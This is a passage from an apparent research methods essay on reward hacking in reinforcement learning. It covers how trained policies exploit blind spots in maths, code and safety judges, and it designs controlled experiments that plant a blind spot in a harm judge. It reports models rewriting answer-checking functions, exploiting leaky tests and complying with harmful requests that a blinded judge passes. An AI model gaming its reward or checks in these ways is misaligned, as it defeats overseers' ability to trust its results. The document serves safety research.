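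The AUROC column covers the 24 runs with the first four judges. It gives the chance that a randomly chosen exploited pattern has a higher score than a randomly chosen unexploited one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Exposure has only a slightly higher AUROC than the false-pass rate, probably because there are many patterns that the judges almost never accept, and those score low on both measures. Predicting which pattern the policy will exploit first is harder. In 5 of the 12 runs, the first pattern the policy exploited was neither the one the judge accepted most often nor the one the policy wrote most often.

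The judges' overall accuracy did not help predict whether the policy would exploit them. One judge was 97.9% accurate on the policy's own answers, and the model it was built from, also used as a judge, was 93.3% accurate. On hard problems, the policy exploited the more accurate judge in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one run. The more accurate judge accepted two of the patterns on over 60% of problems, while the other accepted them on 13% and 37%.

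The 12 runs started from only three fine-tuned models, so they are not fully independent. Lyu and colleagues added ten runs with predictions recorded in advance. In six of these, they taught the model only two patterns, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the examples, and chose each pair so that the pattern with the higher exposure was lower on one of exposure's factors. In four runs, that pattern was 3.6 to 5.6 times as common as the other, but the judge accepted it less often (61% against 90% in two runs, 69% against 86% in the other two). In the remaining two, it was a fifth to a quarter less common, but the judge accepted it three times as often. The policy exploited the higher-exposure pattern first in all six. However, Lyu and colleagues trained only models in which the leading pattern had at least 1.3 times the exposure of the next one, so these runs don't show how well exposure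 predicts which pattern the policy exploits first when the exposures are closer.

The other four runs repeated earlier ones with one pattern masked. A rule rejected that pattern whatever the judge decided, as if a developer had patched the flaw. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues masked the pattern with the highest false-pass rate, and the policy exploited the same pattern as before. In the other two, they masked the pattern the policy had exploited, and it exploited a different one 10 and 20 steps later than it had exploited the original. Exposure correctly predicted the exploited pattern in three of the four runs and the false-pass rate in none, though they had picked runs where the two predictions disagreed. In the run where exposure was wrong, the judge accepted the predicted pattern barely more often than the policy's ordinary answers.

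### Why only hard problems led to exploitation

Exposure doesn't account for how much each accepted answer is worth. On easy problems, some patterns had an exposure as high as 9.4, almost five times the lowest exposure at which the policy exploited a pattern on hard problems, yet the policy exploited none of them. The judges were no stricter on easy problems, accepting 14.7% of the worthless answers in both sets early in training.

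GRPO's advantage formula offers an explanation. If a share q of the group passes, and a flawed answer passes with probability F, its average advantage is roughly

$$\frac{F-q}{\sqrt{8q(1-q)/7}}$$

A pattern that the judge accepts 60% of the time has an average advantage of +0.94 on hard problems, where the judges accepted about 20% of all answers, and −0.08 on easy problems, where they accepted about 64%. The pattern therefore spreads on hard problems but slowly fades on easy ones, because the policy does better by solving those.

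Lyu and colleagues also tried multiplying a version of this advantage by the propensity. The resulting score reached an AUROC of 0.993 on the 24 runs, mostly because it gave low scores to the common patterns on easy problems. This was a secondary analysis, but the only measurement the score needs beyond those for exposure is how often the judge accepts the starting policy's answers.

Easy tasks offer no such protection when a flawed answer earns more than a good one. *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the hosted-training company Prime Intellect, trained a one-billion-parameter model on short writing tasks with checkable rules and secretly added a bonus for using one particular word. The word appeared in half of the answers after 47 steps when the task was so easy that the model always succeeded, and after 77 steps when the model still had room to improve at the task.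 If all the answers do equally well on the task, the bonus is the only difference training can act on.

### Later takeovers

Lyu and colleagues measured exposure on the starting policy, so their measure predicts which pattern the policy exploits first but may not predict later changes. In three of the four low-dose runs where the pattern that initially lost had the higher false-pass rate, the policy began exploiting that pattern too, 10, 20 and 130 steps after the first. By step 300, the second pattern had replaced the first. The second pattern's exposure before training was between 0.89 and 1.46, below the level at which any pattern had taken hold in the main runs.

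The advantage formula also accounts for these takeovers. At first the judge rejects most answers in the group, so even a moderately successful trick scores above the average. As the trick spreads, the share of answers that pass rises towards the trick's own false-pass rate, and its advantage shrinks towards zero. Another pattern can then spread only if the judge accepts it more often and the policy still writes it. In the fourth run, the policy had stopped writing the rival pattern, so the first one remained dominant.

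Low exposure at the start is therefore weak evidence that the policy won't reach the blind spot later in training. Experimenters can repeat the measurement on saved checkpoints, which requires only samples and judge scores.

### How rare a flawed answer can be

The level of 1.92 applies to one training setup, and other setups can amplify much rarer behaviour. Prime Intellect also asked its model for stories about an ancient forest and rewarded a different word in each run. The middle column of the table shows each word's starting rate multiplied by the batch size of 128 stories.

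| Stories with the word before training | Rewarded stories per step at the start | Steps until half the stories had it |
|---|---|---|
| 7.81% | 10 | 11 |
| 1.56% | 2.0 | 18 |
| 0.47% | 0.6 | 44 |
| 0.31% | 0.4 | 45 |
| 0.16% | 0.2 | over 100 |

The rarest word began at about a tenth of Lyu and colleagues' lowest successful exposure, but by step 100 it appeared in 47.7% of the stories and its rate was still rising. A run that stopped at step 50 might have missed it. The learning rate was 100 times higher than in the maths study, which may explain much of the difference. The starting rates are rough estimates, since the three lowest come from one, two and three stories out of 640.

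*SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) gives further reason not to treat any level of exposure as a general threshold. It covers 325 training runs on coding problems whose tests had a loophole, and records when at least half of a policy's answers exploited it. Policies that used the loophole more often before training sometimes took longer to reach that point. The timing also varied with the order of the problems, the learning rate and the number of answers per problem, and more answers tended to bring it forward. These results don't contradict the maths results, because Lyu and colleagues compared patterns competing under one training setup, while Deng and colleagues compared different policies and setups. But they suggest that exposure is better for ranking flaws within a run than for predicting when, or whether, a new run will go wrong.

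Small pilot runs can help estimate when the policy will reach the blind spot. Deng and colleagues fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict when a 4-billion-parameter model would reach the halfway point under eight new setups. The predicted median was off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five real runs of each setup.

Whether a rare behaviour spreads may also depend on how it fits the rest of the training. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) planted flaws in an arithmetic checker so that it passed any answer containing a chosen phrase. Rare phrases that tended to appear in correct answers could become common, because training on arithmetic spread them too, while those that tended to appear in wrong answers died out. A phrase that was common from the start and tended to appear in wrong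 answers could ruin the policy. When the checker passed any answer that named a certain programming language, the policy learned to write code with an arbitrary number as its output. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty checkers, this cut accuracy from 85.6% to 0.6%.

Sampling may also fail to find a behaviour that training could later amplify. EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tried to estimate how often such behaviour occurs. It fine-tuned a copy of the model on examples of the exploit, had the copy write reasoning that leads up to the exploit, and gave that reasoning to the original model as the start of its answer. It then corrected for how unlikely the original model was to begin that way. Early in training, the estimates were still too low by orders of magnitude, so a low estimate can't establish that a behaviour is too rare to matter.

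### Estimating exposure to a harm category

Lyu and colleagues studied one small policy on maths with 14 known patterns, so applying their method to harmful requests is an inference. N would naturally be the number of answers per step to requests inside the blind spot, p the starting policy's compliance rate on those requests, and F the share of harmful answers that the blinded judge passes. Multiplying the three gives the expected number of accepted harmful answers per step. If 10% of the training prompts are inside the blind spot and each step has 256 answers, N is about 26. If the judge passes 91% of harmful answers, a policy that complies 20% of the time would produce about 4.7 accepted harmful answers per step, and one that complies 2% of the time would produce about 0.5.

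Models naturally comply with harmful requests far more often than they give worthless maths answers. *Jev-as-a-Reward* reports that, before safety training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gave harmful answers to 28.7% of the requests in HarmBench, a standard benchmark. But in the first 50 steps of the runs with Jev, only 1.0% to 2.4% of answers to harmful prompts were harmful, by a reference model's labels, and also passed Jev's check with high confidence. That is roughly 1 to 2.5 answers a step across all kinds of harm, and probably an overestimate, since human annotators later agreed with few such labels. A natural blind spot for a single category could therefore have very low exposure, which is one reason to plant a blind spot and include plenty of prompts from it.

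The analogy with maths is poor in one respect. Most honest attempts at a hard maths problem fail, so an accepted trick scores higher than most other attempts. But a refusal of a harmful request nearly always passes a safety judge, so in a no-signal blind spot, exposure could be high and training could still give the policy no push towards harm.

Experimenters can sample groups of eight answers from the starting policy on requests inside the blind spot, score them with the blinded judge and the rest of the reward, and compute the advantages as GRPO would. The average advantage of the harmful answers shows whether training will initially encourage or discourage them, and the number of harmful answers per step shows how often this will happen. The samples should use the training temperature. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of policies that cheat on number puzzles, one model cheated in 96.3%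 of cases when it always chose the most likely next word and in 85.0% when it sampled at temperature 1.

The policy's compliance rate before training matters even if the advantages are all zero, because it limits how much harm the full-coverage judge could remove. If the policy starts out complying with 1% of requests inside the blind spot, the two trained policies can differ by only about one percentage point, unless training on other topics makes one of them more compliant. A few hundred test prompts wouldn't be enough to reliably detect a gap that small.

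If none of 4,000 sampled answers is harmful, the true rate is probably below 0.075%. In the example above, the policy would write about 7,700 answers inside the blind spot over 300 steps, and at that rate at most about six would be harmful. Experimenters could raise that number by adding prompts from the blind spot, starting from a less cautious model, or first teaching the policy some harmful compliance.

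Teaching the behaviour is the surest of these, but it can affect the result. In *Countdown-Code*, a 3-billion-parameter model learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, by changing the puzzle's target number to one it could reach. A 7-billion-parameter model started cheating only after fine-tuning, always by rewriting the function that checked the answer. A policy taught to comply with harmful requests might likewise favour one style of harmful answer. The test would then show how training affects a policy that already complies in that way, and a model without that history might behave differently.

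## Controls that separate transfer from other causes

Suppose a policy trained on a blinded judge complies with 20% of requests for a stranger's address. The judge's blind spot may be the cause, or the policy may have complied just as often before training. Reinforcement learning may also have weakened its refusals regardless of the judge's scores, or compliance may be hard to train away under any judge. To tell these explanations apart, experimenters add runs that each differ from the main one in a single respect.

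### The full-coverage baseline and the starting policy

The full-coverage baseline repeats the training run with an intact judge. If its policy also complies with 20% of the address requests, the blind spot made no difference. Both runs need the same starting weights, prompts, prompt order, learning rate and number of steps. They should also share a random seed, because the two policies may then write identical answers at the first step, which reduces chance differences.

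This baseline depends on a judge that covers the category, and patching a judge with known gaps is a risky way to get one. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (2026) examined test suites that accept wrong software patches and had language models write new tests to close the gaps, but 61.9% of the new tests failed on the correct patch. A hastily patched safety judge might likewise start failing harmless answers, and the two judges would then differ in more than the blind spot. It is safer to start with a judge that already covers the category and remove that category to create the blind spot.

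The starting policy is the easiest control to run because it needs sampling but no training. Comparing it with the trained policy shows whether training made the policy more harmful or just failed to improve it. In the earlier example of a no-signal blind spot, compliance was 20% both before and after training. Without the first figure, the experimenters might report that the judge had taught the policy to comply. For the same reason, Lyu and colleagues counted only the rise in exploitation since step 0, so that a judge's initial mistakes did not count as learned behaviour.

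An average over prompts can hide a few requests that the starting policy nearly always answers. Deng and colleagues sampled their starting policy up to 1,024 times on each coding problem, which gave them a starting rate for each one. A safety test could do the same for each request inside the blind spot, with far fewer samples.

### A comparison on code tests

The closest published comparison of this kind is Zhang (2026), *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, which concerns code instead of harm. MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, checks each program with about three tests, which some wrong programs pass. MBPP+ adds about 105 tests per problem. Zhang trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 250 of these problems for 400 steps, using either the original tests or the extra ones as the reward. Each version had five seeds, and everything else stayed the same. Before any pilot data existed,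 Zhang preregistered the main comparison and the smallest gap that would count as harm, 1.5 percentage points.

The policies trained on leaky tests earned 8.37 points more reward during training than those trained on hardened tests. On 292 held-out problems graded with the hardened tests, they scored only 0.20 points lower, with a 95% upper bound of 0.75 points on the gap. Both groups improved on the starting model, so the small gap isn't explained by training failing in both. But they improved by only about two points, so a gap of 0.75 would be roughly a third of the improvement. With five seeds, the experiment also could not reliably detect gaps smaller than 1.5 points.

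Zhang then asked whether the policy had learned to exploit the leaky tests, and found no sign of it. The share of rewarded programs that failed the hardened tests was 14.5% in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Of 11 recurring wrong outputs that the leaky tests kept rewarding, 9 were already at least as common among the wrong programs that the tests accepted from untrained models. Runs of 800 steps with two other small models showed no rise in the failure rate either, although in one of them an increase of about four points could easily have gone undetected.

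The evidence therefore fits selection of existing errors better than learning of a new exploit. Training with the leaky tests did not correct wrong programs that the model already wrote. GRPO's scoring helps explain why, since a wrong program that passes gets the same reward as a correct one in the same group. The exception is groups where every passing program is wrong, which made up 12% to 14% of groups with at least one pass, but their share did not grow.

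The hardened tests were an imperfect reference. An audit of all 2,821 rewarded programs that failed them found that only 47.6% were verifiably wrong. The rest included correct programs that a faulty test rejected, programs given invalid test inputs, and programs that timed out. The hardened tests also graded the held-out problems, so any bias probably favoured the policies trained on those tests, which makes the small gap more convincing.

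The average might still hide damage on the problems where the tests leaked most. On 47 held-out problems with leaky tests, the policies trained on hardened tests led by 1.60 points, compared with 0.03 points on 81 problems where an advance check had found no leaks. But Zhang made this split after seeing the data, five problems accounted for 60% of the gap, and the difference reversed in a second model. A harm-category test can avoid this ambiguity by defining which cases fall inside the blind spot before training and making them the main comparison.

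### Missing prompts and missing judgement

A policy may stay unsafe on address requests because the judge approved its harmful answers or because the policy was never trained on such requests. These causes are easy to confuse because, in a no-signal blind spot, keeping an address request in the training pool has nearly the same result as deleting it. Either way, the policy's behaviour on addresses depends on what it learns from other prompts.

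Experimenters can separate the effect of the judge's blind spot from the effect of missing training prompts by adding an arm that uses the full-coverage judge but drops all prompts from the removed category. The main blinded arm and the full-coverage baseline keep those prompts. These made-up figures show harmful compliance inside the blind spot under two possible outcomes.

| Judge | Category's prompts | If the blind spot gives no signal | If it rewards harm |
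|---|---|---|---|
| Full coverage | Kept | 2% | 2% |
| Full coverage | Dropped | 9% | 9% |
| Blinded | Kept | 9% | 35% |

In the third column, the blinded judge does the same damage as missing prompts. The policy falls short by 7 points because it got no useful practice and its refusals in other categories carried over only partly. In the last column, the judge's scores add another 26 points to the shortfall by rewarding compliance. Without the middle row, an experimenter would see only that the blinded policy was worse, not whether the judge had encouraged harm.

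The control also catches an easy mistake in planting the blind spot. If the judge and the policy draw on the same labelled dataset, deleting a category from it removes that category from the training of both. The experimenters would then attribute to the judge a gap that the missing prompts alone could have caused. The remedy also depends on the cause, because adding address requests to the training pool does nothing if the judge approves every answer to them.

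When experimenters drop the category's prompts, they should replace them with harmless ones, so that the batch size and the number of prompts from other harm categories stay the same. Replacing them with more fraud and weapons requests would give the policy extra practice at refusing. Experimenters should also drop address requests that belong to a second category, or the policy will still practise on them. A fourth combination, the blinded judge without the category's prompts, is rarely worth running, because almost none of the remaining prompts fall in the judge's blind spot.

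### Training without a safety reward

Reinforcement learning can change how often a policy refuses even if no part of the reward concerns safety. A reward for helpfulness may reduce refusals in every category. Even an uninformative reward can alter a policy. Zhang cites earlier work in which random rewards produced large gains on a maths benchmark, a side effect of how GRPO limits the size of its updates.

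To measure this effect, experimenters keep the prompts and the rest of the reward the same but set the safety score to 1 for every answer. If compliance inside the blind spot is 40% in this run, 2% under the full-coverage judge and 12% under the blinded judge, most of the safety the policy learned in other categories carried into the blind spot. Without the 40% figure, experimenters can't tell whether 12% is a large or small failure. When safety is the whole reward, fixing its score at 1 gives every answer the same reward, so the policy barely changes and the starting policy can serve as the control instead.

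### Scattering the same errors at random

A blinded judge makes more mistakes than a full-coverage judge, so its policy may be less safe simply because the reward is less accurate. To rule this out, experimenters train another policy on a judge that makes the same number of extra mistakes, spread at random over all harm categories.

Take the clean blind spot from the earlier made-up check, where the full judge passed 6% of harmful answers inside and 5% outside, and the blinded judge passed 91% and 6%. If a tenth of the policy's harmful answers fall inside, the full judge passes 5.1% of all harmful answers and the blinded judge 14.5%. The scattered version starts from the full judge and turns a fail on a harmful answer into a pass with probability

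$$\frac{0.145-0.051}{1-0.051}\approx 0.10$$

The two flawed judges now have the same overall error rate. How much that rate matters depends on where the errors fall, and noisy-reward research gives a way to calculate this. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, model a checker that passes wrong answers at a constant rate $\rho_0$ and fails correct ones at a constant rate $\rho_1$. If the true reward is $r$, the average reward that the policy receives is

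$$(1-\rho_0-\rho_1)\,r+\rho_0$$

The final $\rho_0$ is the same for every answer, so it cancels when GRPO compares answers within a group. This leaves the true difference between good and bad answers, shrunk by the factor in brackets, usually written J. GRPO also divides by the spread of the rewards, so the difference doesn't shrink by exactly J. If the safety judge never fails a safe answer, J is one minus the judge's false-pass rate.

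| Judge | J inside the blind spot | J outside |
|---|---|---|
| Full coverage | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Blinded | 0.09 | 0.94 |
| Scattered errors | 0.85 | 0.86 |

The scattered judge keeps about 85% of the signal everywhere, while the blinded judge keeps 9% inside the blind spot. If the two trained policies end up equally unsafe in the blind spot, the reward's accuracy explains the result, rather than the location of its errors.

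### Why persistent errors differ from random ones

Random errors give a policy no pattern to exploit, while a persistent error rewards the same sort of answer every time. Egashira and colleagues compared the two on arithmetic. When their checker made moderate numbers of random errors, training took longer but reached a similar final accuracy. When the checker accepted any answer sufficiently close to the right one, the policy soon learned to give approximate answers. By about step 50, the checker was accepting nearly all wrong answers, so further training could correct little. A random error rate can't rise this way because the policy can't learn to trigger the errors.

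Most evidence that reinforcement learning tolerates faulty checkers concerns random errors. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) flipped the test results for whole groups of programs, with a new random draw each time a problem came up. With up to 20% of groups flipped, an 8-billion-parameter model scored within one point, on a 100-point scale, of the model trained on clean rewards. The confidence interval at 20% ran from 2.9 points worse to 1.8 points better. The paper states that these experiments do not model persistent blind spots.

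Tolerance of reward errors also varies between models. *Checking the Checkers* describes one study in which Qwen2.5-7B scored 72.0% on a maths benchmark after training with the rewards for 40% of questions flipped, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. In the same study, Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when 30% were flipped. A scattered-error run on the policy being tested is therefore more informative than a tolerance figure from a different policy.

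The leaky code tests show that persistent errors needn't be disastrous either. But each wrong program fitted only one problem, and for the most persistent error Zhang examined, the 55 verified wrong programs were all different. In the arithmetic experiments, by contrast, one habit earned a reward on every problem. Complying with address requests is also a single habit that works across a whole category, so a harm-category blind spot may be easier to exploit than a leaky test suite.

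### Building the scattered-error judge

The scattered errors should all be false passes, because a blind spot produces false passes, and some studies find that these do more damage than false rejections. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a 10% rate of one error or the other and averaged the results over three seeds and six maths benchmarks. Accuracy fell from 48.4% to 47.8% with false rejections and to 46.8% with false passes. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) studied code with five runs per setting, and J was 0.3 in both noisy conditions compared here. According to *Checking the Checkers*, the score was 20.8 with a perfect checker, 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false passes.

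These differences are small, and not every experiment can detect them. Plesner and colleagues also varied the two error rates separately, but their design could not show which error was worse. For each group of answers, one random draw decided whether to turn every fail into a pass, and another decided whether to turn every pass into a fail. Either change alone gave every answer in the group the same reward, which removed the training signal. Swapping the two rates therefore left the training signal unchanged, except in groups with badly formatted answers.

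In safety training, there is another reason to leave out false rejections. A judge that sometimes rejects harmless answers may teach the policy to refuse more often in general. That would reduce harmful compliance everywhere and make the scattered-error policy look safer than the number of mistakes alone would.

Experimenters must also choose whether to scatter errors over answers or prompts. Plesner and colleagues found that flipping the rewards for 10% of individual programs gave a best score of 86.4, against 89.1 when they flipped whole groups and 90.0 with clean rewards, though the 86.4 comes from only two seeds. Individual flips change the ranking within a group. If the blind spot is an override that passes every answer to a request, a closer control passes every answer to a fixed random set of harmful prompts from all categories. These errors are persistent but don't line up with any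 topic, so the policy can still learn from other prompts in each category that the judge scores correctly.

If the errors are assigned by answer, a program can choose which answers to misjudge reproducibly by computing a number from each answer's text. Cai and colleagues did this in a test where the errors also depended on the answer's format. Identical answers always got the same verdict, but rewording an answer could change it. Uncorrected training in that test lowered the model's average score on six maths benchmarks from 20.3% to 17.6%, even though the checker was right most of the time. A judge whose errors are meant to be scattered therefore needs a check that they don't track length, format or any other feature of the answer.

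The two judges make the same number of errors only at the start of training. As the policy stops giving harmful answers outside the blind spot, the scattered judge has fewer chances to make mistakes, while the blinded judge may keep passing harmful answers inside the blind spot. Experimenters should log each judge's false passes at every step and report both totals. Keeping the totals equal would require the scattered judge to pass a growing share of the remaining harmful answers, until it was no longer mostly accurate.

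### What weak monitors show

A public benchmark of defences against reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the reward instead of doing the task) illustrates how little we can learn from a judge's accuracy alone. It trains Qwen3-4B on coding problems where the model can overwrite the function that checks its program. Before this training, the model overwrote the function or tried to in 0.09% of answers. After training without a defence, it succeeded in about 79%.

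One defence uses a monitor that flags answers using the exploit and removes their reward for correctness. A monitor with perfect information kept the exploit near zero. When some of its verdicts were flipped at random, leaving it 90% accurate, one of three runs learned the exploit and exploitation averaged 15%. Another monitor, which read the model's internal activations, was only about 80% accurate during training, yet no run with its penalty learned the exploit. A language-model judge fell to about 50% accuracy but still caught roughly 85% to 95% of the exploits. Its penalty also gave some protection, but its many false alarms made the policy worse at coding.

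The arithmetic of the failed run explains how random misses can be enough. A caught exploit earned 0.5 for correct formatting, and a missed one earned 3.5. With 10% missed, the average was

$$0.9\times0.5+0.1\times3.5=0.8$$

Most honest attempts failed and earned 0.5, so the exploit still earned more reward. In safety training, as calculated earlier, random misses alone would not make harmful answers earn more reward than refusals unless the reward also counts helpfulness. A scattered-error run tests whether this holds for the reward in use.

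### Moving the blind spot

A result from one category may reflect something peculiar to it; privacy requests, for example, might be unusually hard to tell from harmless ones. The experimenters therefore remove a different category in other runs, much as Lyu and colleagues rotated the doses of their worthless answers.

Moving the blind spot also shows whether a judge has become laxer in general. Suppose one judge misses privacy violations and another misses fraud. If compliance with requests that violate privacy rises only in the policy trained on the first judge, that judge's blind spot is the likely cause. If it rises in both policies, the cause is probably something the judges share, such as a shorter rubric or a less careful reading of the answer. The policy trained on the fraud-blind judge therefore also serves as a control for privacy.

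The chosen categories should differ in how closely they resemble other harms. Copyright would be a good example of a category that is unlike most others, and fraud of one that is similar to them. If three similar categories were chosen, their results could match and still not hold for the rest.

### A blind spot that policies reliably exploit

If the blinded policy is as safe as the baseline, the blind spot may not transfer, or the run may have been too short to reveal it. A positive control rules out the second explanation by using a flaw that should produce a large effect. In the maths experiments of Lyu and colleagues, the judge that accepted every answer that lacked a boxed result served as this control.

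As a positive control for a harm category, experimenters can reward harmful answers above refusals inside the same region, starting from a policy that sometimes gives harmful answers. The prompts, learning rate, number of steps and evaluation should match the main runs. If compliance inside the region doesn't rise sharply, the setup could not have detected a subtler effect either, and the experimenters should lengthen the run or raise the exposure before interpreting other results. A successful positive control shows that the setup can detect a strong effect, but not that a weak one would appear in the same number of steps.

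Checking the training code on the coding benchmark takes less compute, because the undefended policy learned the exploit in about 80 to 100 steps in every run. But the benchmark doesn't involve refusals or a safety judge, so it can't replace a positive control on harm.

### Seeds

Two runs with identical settings can end very differently, because the policy samples different answers and may or may not find the flaw early. In the reward-hacking benchmark, most runs with a defense either suppressed the exploit completely or ended with it in 40% to 60% of answers, so an average over them doesn't describe any of them. The researchers concluded that a single run would often have misled them.

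If a blind spot leads to exploitation in one run out of three, the probability that no run shows it is $(2/3)^3$, or about 30%, with three seeds and about 13% with five. Experimenters should therefore report every run separately, along with the average.

The number of seeds also limits what a statistical test can establish. A simple paired test computes the probability that chance alone would make the blinded policy worse than its baseline in every seed. With three pairs, that probability is $1/2^3$, or 12.5%, so even a perfectly consistent result can't reach the usual 5% threshold. With five pairs it is 3.1%, the lowest value Zhang's version of the test could return. Adding test prompts doesn't solve this problem, because it only measures the same few policies more precisely.

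### A run grid

Crossing 3 removed categories with 4 judge arms (full coverage, blinded, scattered errors and no safety reward) and 3 seeds makes 36 runs, but some are duplicates. The full-coverage and no-safety-reward arms are the same for all three categories, and so is the scattered-error arm if the three blind spots cause similar numbers of mistakes. Training each shared arm only once per seed leaves 18 distinct runs and room for two other controls.

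| Arm | Prompts from the removed category | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Blinded judge | Kept | 3 categories × 3 seeds = 9 |
| Full-coverage judge | Kept | 3 |
| Full-coverage judge | Dropped | 3 categories × 3 seeds = 9 |
| Scattered errors | Kept | 3 |
| No safety reward | Kept | 3 |
| Positive control | Kept | 3 |
| Total | | 30 |

Using the starting policy as a control requires only sampling from it. Testing three categories also gives three chances to find a difference by luck, so the experimenters should specify the main comparisons in advance and adjust for their number. Lyu and colleagues did so for their five main tests with the Holm method, which requires stronger evidence from each test when there are several.

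The compute needed depends mostly on the policy's size. The benchmark's runs with a 4-billion-parameter model took about 12 GPU-hours each for 200 steps, so 30 runs would take about 360 GPU-hours. Plesner and colleagues report about 64 GPU-hours per run for models roughly twice that size, or about 1,900 for 30 runs. Using a large safety judge would increase both totals.

Experimenters with a small budget should first cut the run without a safety reward, especially if safety is the whole reward. They can cut the scattered-error runs next, since those help explain a difference but aren't needed to find one. After that, they can drop the third category and keep the missing-prompts arm for only one of the remaining two. With a single positive-control run, this leaves 13 runs: 6 blinded, 3 with full coverage, 3 without the category's prompts and 1 positive control. Any leftover money should go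 to two more seeds for the blinded and full-coverage arms, which adds 6 runs and allows the paired test to reach the 5% threshold.

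## Measuring compliance inside and outside the blind spot

After training, experimenters give every policy the same set of new harmful requests, some inside the blind spot and some outside it. Harmful compliance is the share of these requests that a policy answers harmfully.

### Transfer and the transfer fraction

Written as a formula, with c for harmful compliance, transfer inside the blind spot is

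$$T_{\text{in}} = c_{\text{in}}^{\text{blinded}} - c_{\text{in}}^{\text{full}}$$

Transfer outside, $T_{\text{out}}$, is the same difference on the other requests. Suppose a policy complies with 40% of the inside requests before training, 4% after training with the full judge, and 22% after training with the blinded judge. Transfer inside is then 18 percentage points. If outside compliance after training is 4% with the full judge and 5% with the blinded judge, transfer outside is 1 percentage point.

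How bad 18 points is depends on how much full training could remove. The transfer fraction takes this into account:

$$F = \frac{c^{\text{blinded}} - c^{\text{full}}}{c^{\text{start}} - c^{\text{full}}} = \frac{22-4}{40-4} = 50\%$$

Full training reduced compliance by 36 points, and the blind spot eliminated half of that improvement. If this fraction is 0%, the policy is as safe as if the judge had seen everything. At 100% it is no safer than before training, and above 100% it is less safe. If the policy in the example had started at 20% compliance instead of 40%, transfer would still be 18 points, but the fraction would be 18/16, or about 113%.

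The fraction becomes unreliable when full training reduces compliance only slightly. If compliance falls only from 6% to 4%, an error of one percentage point in the blinded policy's rate changes the fraction by 50 percentage points. It is safer to report all three compliance rates along with the fraction, and to omit the fraction if full training made no clear difference.

### The share of harm and the amount of harm

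Experimenters can also follow a single training run over time and check whether the remaining harmful answers fall inside or outside the blind spot. For example, they could compare 1,000 answers to harmful requests before and after training, keeping the mix of requests the same.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful answers inside the blind spot | 60 | 30 |
| Harmful answers outside | 240 | 20 |
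| Share of harmful answers inside | 20% | 60% |

The amount of harm inside the blind spot halved, but its share of total harm tripled because harm outside fell faster. This pattern is concentration. The share alone doesn't distinguish it from escape, in which training pushes harm into the blind spot and the amount there grows.

*Jev-as-a-Reward* makes this distinction with two measures, both based on the number of harmful answers that the judge confidently passed. The share is that number divided by all harmful answers, and the amount is that number divided by all answers to harmful prompts. The study compares the first 50 training steps with steps 150 to 299. A run counts as escape if the 95% confidence interval for the change in the amount lies wholly above zero, and it passes if the interval lies wholly below zero. Otherwise, the run goes to human annotators. The study found both concentration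 and escape, depending on the reward.

Concentration doesn't rule out transfer. If the full judge would have cut the 60 inside answers to 5, the blind spot accounts for 25 of the 30 that remain. The transfer fraction is those 25 divided by the 55 answers the full judge would have removed, or 45%. The share also depends on how many requests fall inside the blind spot, so it can't be compared between studies with different mixes of inside and outside requests.

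### Why the training judge cannot grade the result

A blinded judge that passes 91% of harmful answers inside its blind spot would report about 2% compliance there for a policy that actually complies with 22% of requests. The full-coverage judge is also a poor grader, because the policy trained on it learns to avoid the harmful answers it catches, and those that remain are disproportionately ones it misses. Using it to grade both policies would make the baseline look too safe and exaggerate transfer. Experimenters therefore need a reference grader, a judge used only for measurement.

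In *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, Zhou (2026) measured how far a training judge's scores can drift from the truth. A model answered grade-school maths problems, judged its own answers without seeing the solutions, and was then trained to prefer the answers it had accepted. Zhou also used a program that played no part in training to check each final answer against the known solution. On 1,319 test problems, the judge's pass rate rose from 0.72 to 0.94, while true accuracy stayed at about 0.20. When Zhou instead rewarded answers that exactly matched the solution, the gap between pass rate and accuracy barely changed during training, so the judge's reward probably caused it to widen.

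Judges that had taken no part in training also accepted more of the wrong answers. A Llama judge accepted 57% of them, up from 48%, and a Gemma judge accepted 92%, up from 76%. Even a panel that required a Qwen, a Llama and a Gemma judge to agree passed 55%, up from 44%. But Zhou had deliberately kept accuracy low by having the model answer without reasoning first. When the model could reason, its accuracy was much higher, and the gap between pass rate and accuracy was only about 0.09 to 0.13.

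Some categories of harm allow something close to the hidden anchor, though not an exact equivalent. For privacy, experimenters could give the policy a document containing an invented person's address, ask for the address, and have a program check whether it appears in the answer. This check covers only one kind of harmful answer, but training can't make it more lenient.

Drift can also appear late in training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical questions, with GPT-4o mini grading each answer against a list of criteria. Every 20 steps, both GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger model from another developer, graded the model's answers to a separate medical benchmark. Both scores rose until about step 240, when the stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2%. It then fell while the training judge's score climbed to 72%, and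 the gap widened from 29 to 44 points.

The stronger judge may just be stricter, so Yang and colleagues drew no conclusion from the size of the gap. But constant strictness can't make one score fall while the other rises. The stronger judge's errors could still have changed as the answers changed, and nearly every setting had only one run.

Leaving out a random part of the criteria at each training step reduced the drift. With about half left out, the stronger judge's score averaged 30.1% over steps 400 to 600, compared with 28.2% with the full list. With about 60% left out, it fell to 27.7%. The missing criteria change at every step, so, as with random errors, the policy has no fixed gap to exploit.

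### How Qwen3Guard's developers graded their policy

The Qwen team at Alibaba faced the same grading problem when it used its safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, as a reward. In the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), the team says it graded the trained policy with Qwen3-235B, a large general model, and WildGuard, a safety classifier from another developer, instead of Qwen3Guard because of the risk of "metric hack". These results are for a 4-billion-parameter policy with its reasoning mode off.

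| Policy | Safe, by Qwen3-235B | Safe, by WildGuard | Refusal rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 47.5% | 64.7% | 12.9% |
| Rewarded for safety only | 99.7% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
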